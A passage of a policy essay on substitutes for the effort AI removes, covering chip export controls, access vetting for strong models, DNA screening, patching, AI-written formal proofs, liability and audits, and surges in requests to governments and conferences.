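Supporters of strict controls want to preserve the American lead in computing power. Critics, the best known of whom is Huang, say controls push China to build its own supply faster and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated the effects of each approach. In its transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws permission to sell China the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip.

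The table shows how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese companies could use:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are entirely right, Chinese production would grow fast under strict controls but slowly under the transactional policy. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, though strict controls would have given a larger lead in 2027. If Chinese production would grow at the same speed under both policies, strict controls would leave a larger lead in 2030 as well. So on Rhodium's figures, strict controls would be no worse than the transactional policy in 2030, even if the critics are right. They could be worse after 2030, when a China with its own factories would no longer need to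 care about American rules.

Rhodium links the choice to how quickly AI will speed up AI research. If the leader could soon use its models to pull decisively ahead, the 2027 figures matter most. If the effect is gradual, there is more reason to worry about 2030 and later. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. It also thinks that under either policy, the United States would first have to stop smuggling and unregulated renting.

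There is evidence on both sides of whether the controls pushed China to make its own chips. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast by 2025. They put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 90% before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that it had dropped to 50%. But China had already named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the main American chip controls, so it would probably have pursued its own supply anyway. McGuire expected Huawei to make one to two million AI chips in 2026, and Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million is in the middle of that range. The controls may have made China try harder, but its chip output has not yet been surprisingly high.

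Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- **What Chinese companies buy when they have a choice.** Washington agreed to allow H200 sales in December 2025. If Beijing blocks chips that America is willing to sell, looser rules can't keep China dependent. McGuire thought its earlier refusal of a weaker chip was a negotiating tactic. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China, so this test is on hold.
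- **What Chinese developers train on.** Over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. A new count for 2025 and 2026 would show whether dependence is falling, and how much of the fall came before each tightening of the rules.
- **Output after a tightening.** If Chinese production of memory and working chips rises well above forecasts made before the new rules, the critics' case gets stronger. If it stays on the forecast path, the rules probably made little difference to China's efforts.

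For now, the case for strict controls looks stronger, at least if the aim is to preserve a lead in computing power over the next few years. Keeping buyers dependent on Nvidia's software is a weak reason to loosen controls when agents are making it easy to switch. But the critics could still be right about the 2030s, and these figures don't include lost sales or damage to relations with allies.

### Identity checks for the strongest models

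A developer can introduce identity checks in weeks, without a new factory or statute. Anthropic's verification programmes for its Mythos models are company policy. The US government has recently moved away from a related measure, export controls on the parameters of some AI models. A January 2025 rule would have imposed them, but it was never enforced, and November's chip rule removed that category of control.

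An identity check relies partly on the developer's physical possession of the model, which stays on its servers. The vetting itself is closer to friction. Suppose 20,000 people apply for access, 20 of them with bad intentions, and the developer refuses 90% of those 20 and 5% of everyone else. It will turn away 18 people who might do harm and 999 who would not. That may be worthwhile if the remaining risk is a pandemic, but probably not if it is an ordinary website hack.

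These numbers also depend on each person applying only once. With a 10% chance of getting through each time, someone who applied under seven identities would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The strength of the check therefore depends on how hard it is to get another identity. The maintainers of curl found that banning people achieved little when a new account was free. Checking an applicant's employer or professional record makes another identity harder to get, but it also excludes more of the people who ought to have access, such as independent researchers, students and volunteers who maintain software in their spare time.

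Those exclusions matter for safety as well as fairness. A large bank with a security department can easily prove that it deserves access to a strong model for finding flaws, but the volunteer whose code the bank depends on may have no employer to vouch for them. An AI developer could reduce the harm by accepting evidence of work, such as a history of maintaining a public project, and by letting rejected applicants appeal.

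Access controls also concentrate power. A few companies decide who may use the best tools for defending computers or studying disease, and some applicants may be their competitors. The remote-access rule has a similar effect on chips, because its exemption in the five countries favours companies with American owners. The vetting also collects sensitive information that would be very valuable to a thief. A security team that uses a restricted model may have to reveal who its members are, what they are working on and which flaws they have found.

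All these burdens continue after the checks stop helping. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write exploits about six months after the withheld Mythos Preview could. Once open-weight models have a capability, checks on it inconvenience honest users and hardly affect attackers. A developer should test the best open-weight models on each capability it restricts, and lift the restriction once they match its own model. Checks are most useful just after a capability appears, while defenders are still fixing what the new model can attack.

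### Screening DNA orders

A supplier of synthetic DNA can still refuse an order even if the customer designed the sequence with a model that nobody controls. To screen an order, the supplier compares its sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years, so governments can extend screening faster than they can build a new system. Suppliers pay for the staff, and some legitimate researchers wait longer for their orders.

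The American rules have applied to only some buyers. In 2024, the White House science office issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which told researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders. It did not cover companies spending their own money. In May 2025, an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed without a new version.

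Screening DNA orders depends on customers needing a physical product, and better software doesn't remove that need. Comparing orders with a list of known dangerous sequences works well for those sequences, but design software can produce new ones, so suppliers have to keep updating their methods. Customers can also make DNA on machines in their own laboratories, where no supplier sees the order, so it goes unscreened unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine.

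Voluntary screening also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that their competitors skip. A buyer who wants to avoid questions needs only one supplier that doesn't ask them. A law requiring every supplier and machine maker to screen would remove that disadvantage within the country that passed it, but not abroad. Regulators could measure how well screening works by sending suppliers unannounced, harmless test orders and publishing how many the suppliers stopped to question.

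## Replacing friction with faster repair, legal duties and deliberate hurdles

Unlike a customer who orders DNA, someone who wants to break into a website or send a ministry a thousand complaints needs only a computer and a model. Once people can download a good enough model, no supplier can refuse them. The remaining options start from the fact that the act has become easy. Software makers can fix weaknesses before attackers use them, lawmakers can make someone legally responsible for the harm, and an overloaded office can make each request harder to send.

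### Faster patches and shorter deadlines

Faster repair is the right choice when somebody maintains the software and its users install updates. Writing the fix is no longer the slow part, since repairs in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes on average. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source projects, which shows where the work gets stuck. On 2 November it looked like this:

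| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so not all the reported flaws have been confirmed. In the company's spring count, 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had a fix. The share with a fix has since doubled to 12%, but the backlog of unrepaired reports has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace. Funding reviewers and maintainers would therefore shorten the queue, while a model that finds flaws faster would add to it. Projects have released fixes for 629 flaws, but some users won't have installed them.

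Official deadlines push users to install fixes sooner, which shortens the patch gap. In 2021, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to repair most newly listed exploited flaws within two weeks. The order doesn't bind private companies, and many organisations take much longer.

A short deadline for every flaw would be a mistake, because a rushed update can break things. Suppose one rushed update in 50 causes an outage that costs $20,000, an average of $400 per update. If a break-in would cost $1 million, rushing is worthwhile only when waiting would raise the chance of one by more than 1 in 2,500. Flaws that attackers are already using easily exceed that threshold, but most flaws probably don't, since Garrity's data suggest that attackers use very few of them.

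Deadlines do not help against flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, or with products whose makers have stopped issuing fixes. The owner of an unsupported router can only replace or disconnect it.

### Machine-checked proofs

A more ambitious approach is to remove a whole class of flaws before anyone looks for them. In *formal verification*, someone writes a specification, which states the property a program should have, and a mathematical model of the computer that will run the program. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms every step.

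A proof covers every possible input. Testing can't give the same assurance because there are too many inputs to try. A file of only ten bytes has 2⁸⁰ possible contents, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 38 billion years.

Proofs of correctness used to be too expensive for nearly all software. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, an average of fewer than two lines of code per person per working day.

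Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits AI agents because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Agents have the same advantage when they write exploits, but with proofs it helps the defender.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem presented a large-scale use of AI for formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes, and restated each test as a property that should hold for every input. Claude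 then wrote the proof, and a proof checker called Rocq verified it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines of proof.

The proofs establish that a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They leave a good deal uncovered:

- **Other ways into the library.** The proofs apply to 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed in data. Code that an attacker can reach only by another route may still have flaws.
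- **Large inputs.** They cover inputs under 64 megabytes.
- **Other computers.** The model describes a program doing one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip, with Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and PCs use x86 chips.
- **Wrong behaviour that isn't a crash.** A program that shows one customer's records to another exits perfectly normally.
- **Unpatched copies.** Claude had to repair bugs in some of the code before it could finish. Anyone still running the old version has the old bugs.

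The comparison with seL4 therefore overstates AI's achievement. The seL4 proof established that the code meets its specification, which is much more than not crashing. Still, a few weeks for 123 libraries is an enormous improvement, and memory errors are the kind of flaw that agents find most easily.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on an x86 chip. Their project uses leading AI models guided by experts, so specialists are still needed.

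As proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec* about a set of AI-written proofs that led to 16 bug fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them did not establish that the remaining code was correct. Their company sells help with specifications, so it benefits from this argument, but they are right. If a specification omits a prohibition, code can do what should have been prohibited and still be proved correct. Galois, another company that sells verification, hopes in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that proofs could end the race to patch. That seems plausible for memory errors but not for mistakes in what the designers intended.

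Proofs are most worthwhile for small, very widely used programs. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor suggests verifying codebases of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. Larger systems and projects with tighter schedules need other measures.

### Liability, audits and incident reports

Repair protects the target even when nobody knows who the attacker is, but legal duties only work if a court or regulator has somebody to hold responsible. They are a good choice when the responsible party is known, is within legal reach and has something to lose.

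*Liability* makes a person or company pay for harm it causes. Lawmakers needn't know which precautions are best, because liability gives companies a reason to find out. This incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the firm can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $50,000. It has little financial reason to spend $1 million on precautions that would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap if insurers know enough to price the risk.

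*Audits* can find a problem before it does harm. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies and the White House task force agreed on its first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

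Four weeks is very fast for a new safeguard, and the accord could move that quickly partly because it requires so little. Faisal points out that it has no penalty for missing a date. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. The administration chose this approach deliberately. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praises working with AI companies instead of regulating them. These audits will be more useful if the companies let auditors see sensitive evidence and publish the conclusions, as Anthropic partly did with METR.

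*Incident reporting* requires a company to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, so that others can prepare. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Reports come too late to protect the first victim, and a company can report only what it has noticed. Agents will also make reports easier to write, so a regulator that demands too many could end up like the maintainers of curl, reading submissions that took their senders almost no effort.

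All of these duties get weaker as the actor gets harder to reach:

| Duty | Known company at home | Known company abroad | Unknown person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims can sue | Victims can collect only where the company has assets, or where a foreign court cooperates | Nobody, unless investigators identify the person |
| Audits | A regulator, if a statute requires them; nobody, under a voluntary accord | A government or large customer can demand an audit as a condition of doing business | Nobody |
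| Incident reports | A regulator can fine a company that stays silent | A regulator can make reports a condition of access to the market | Nobody, though a victim or service provider can report the attack |

The last column is the most serious, because cheap skilled labour increases the number of capable people whom nobody is watching. Lawmakers can partly make up for this by putting the duty on someone connected to the attack who is easier to find, such as the company that rented out the computers or sold insecure software. This doesn't help against a person who runs a downloaded model on their own machine, but it gives likely targets a reason to repair their systems, which may be the most useful thing liability can do about unknown attackers.

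### Rules that wait for automation

Complying with new legal duties costs money, which burdens small companies most. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) observe that AI will make much of this work cheaper too. Agents could run safety tests, watch for incidents and draft reports for regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they agree on what they call an *automatability trigger*, where a legislature passes a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it.

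Their example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halved the cost, compared with using the internet. Companies now need human experts to judge this, which a small developer may not be able to afford. Under the trigger, the law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed which:

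- could tell whether the law covered a given model;
- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could easily review.

All of O'Keefe and Frazier's numbers are illustrative. People would have to check the results even with these low error rates. If companies tested 1,000 models and five were dangerous, the test would flag those five and about ten harmless ones.

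Establishing the error rates is a harder problem. Even the Active Site trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling in beginners' odds of success, and the sample law depends on a smaller change. Without a reliable way to find out which models help beginners, no official could honestly certify that a test is wrong only 1% of the time, so the law might never take effect.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could come too late if dangerous abilities arrive before compliance tools do. The risk is probably greatest in biology, where agents have been slower to replace skill than in software. A legislature could limit this risk by adding a deadline, so that the law takes effect when the test is ready or after two years, whichever comes first. That would weaken the protection against premature regulation, but it would stop a technical delay from becoming a permanent exemption.

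Triggers suit duties that consist of paperwork and computer tests, but not guarding a data centre, which requires people on site. Automation also can't shorten a compulsory waiting period, such as a six-month adaptation buffer before a developer releases a model's weights.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that a company using an approved compliance tool could get fewer inspections, or a presumption in court that it had obeyed the law. This would encourage companies to adopt the tools, but a flaw in a popular tool would then cause many companies to miss the same violations while having the same legal protection.

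### Surges in requests to governments

Some acts are lawful and often desirable, and become a problem only when too many people do them, so banning them or suing over them would make no sense. An office that receives too many requests can put back some of the effort that AI removed, by charging a fee, limiting how many requests each person may send, checking identities or asking people to appear in person.

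The best evidence on this comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They looked for surges in the number or complexity of requests to governments in 12 countries, across 13 areas such as benefits, courts and access to information. With the help of language models, they listed 2,288 candidate services. A case had to meet three conditions:

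1. There was a plausible way for AI to make requests to that service easier.
2. An official statement or another good source reported a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
3. The government or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

A human reviewer checked every case and kept 84, from 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. In 87% of cases, people had used a model to write sophisticated text with little effort, then completed the rest of the process by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own.

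German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, received 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and some of the courts largely blame AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. But most users appear to have acted in good faith, and many had probably been entitled to complain all along.

The study can't establish that AI caused these surges or how common they are. Demand also changes with the economy, policy and the news, and in some of the services it began to rise before ChatGPT came out. The study only included cases where somebody blamed AI, so it can't test whether the blame was correct, and it misses surges that nobody attributed to AI. Officials can recognise a model's prose in a long letter, but they can't tell whether AI filled in a short form, so the real number of surges may well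 be higher.

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases. They introduced their own AI tools in 21, added hurdles in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some senders' internet addresses during a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that hurdles are the fastest response and will probably prevent most operational trouble, but often make access less fair. Redesigning a service avoids this trade-off but can take years.

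A fee illustrates the unfairness, because it selects people by what they stand to gain and can afford, which is a poor guide to who deserves help. Suppose an office charges $30. Someone with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 expects to gain $100, so they pay the fee. Someone with a 60% chance of recovering $40 expects to gain only $24, so they don't apply, although their claim is much stronger. Refunding the fee to successful applicants would bring the second person back, if they can afford to pay $30 upfront, but it wouldn't deter the first. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

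Other hurdles have different weaknesses. A limit on requests per person works only if the office knows who each person is, and it doesn't prevent someone from sending a 4,000-page letter, which requires a separate limit on length. Appearing in person is hard to automate, but requiring it excludes people who are ill, live far away or can't take time off work. Captchas no longer reliably distinguish people from machines.

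Services such as courts and tax offices are most at risk, because a successful request is worth a lot and a difficult application used to deter people. Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to identify these services now, link them to digital identity systems where possible, and work out which responses would be legal. An office that does this before a surge can choose a fairer response than one that has to start charging at short notice.

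### STOC's videos

Some hurdles are much harder for the people an organisation wants to deter than for everyone else. The conference STOC is trying one with its required videos. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027.

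STOC limited each author to five papers and made names and submissions public. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the work. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides but not to give the presentation.

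An author who understands a paper can record such a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't may have to spend weeks learning the subject or risk embarrassment in front of experts. The video therefore restores some of the information that the work of writing a paper used to provide. A fee would not do this, because both authors would pay the same amount.

STOC later listed 1,665 submissions, more than the top of the forecast. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules, so this doesn't mean they failed. A cap of five papers has no effect on someone who used to submit one and now submits three. The videos may improve the quality of submissions more than they reduce the number, but reviewers need time to watch them. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would last about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reviewers don't have to watch them,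 so the videos may work mostly by deterring authors who worry that someone will.

The organisers call the rules experiments, and authors can ask for exceptions. A useful test would compare how well speakers answer questions in June 2027 with how well they did before. The same idea could work for security reports if a project asked unknown senders to explain the flaw in a short call. It would work badly for welfare claims, because an applicant can deserve help without being able to explain the law.

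### Choosing a substitute

Quick and slow substitutes often work best together. A temporary hurdle, such as a fee, can protect an office while officials redesign its process. The hurdle should have an end date, because once it has cleared the queue, the office has little reason to finish the redesign.

The times below are rough estimates for an organisation that has the legal power to act:

| Lost friction | Substitute | Speed | Cost | Main weakness |
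|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble of leaving a supplier that forbids some uses | A law against those uses, with audits | Weeks for a voluntary accord; years for a statute | Auditors and compliance staff | Users who are abroad or unknown |
| Labour of copying a program | Keeping the code on the maker's servers; copyright claims | At once for new products; years in court | Hosting and lawyers | Rivals can still imitate what the program does |
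| Difficulty of moving AI work to other chips | Controls on chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Months, with some already in force | Lost sales and disputes with allies | Smuggling, and allies who refuse to join |
| Skill needed to attack maintained software | Restricted model access at first; faster patches and deadlines | Days to months | Reviewers, maintainers and occasional outages | Fixes that nobody installs |
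| Skill needed to attack small, widely used programs | Machine-checked proofs | Weeks for simple properties; longer for others | Computing and specialists to write specifications | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Skill needed to attack unsupported devices | Replacing or disconnecting them | Months to years | New equipment | Owners who don't know they have them |
| Labour of working out a secret training method | Controls on large amounts of computing power | Months | Lost sales and checks on customers | Methods that a small experiment can confirm |
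| Laboratory skill | Screening of DNA orders; vetting by contract laboratories | Months where suppliers already screen | Suppliers' staff and delays to research | Suppliers and machines outside the system |
| Effort of sending a request to an office | Fees, limits or identity checks first; a redesigned service later | Days to weeks for hurdles; years for a redesign | Applicants' money and time; investment in new systems | People with good claims who give up |
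| Effort as a sign of quality in papers and reports | Caps, real names and live or recorded explanations | A few months | Authors' and reviewers' time | Reviewers too busy to watch or listen |
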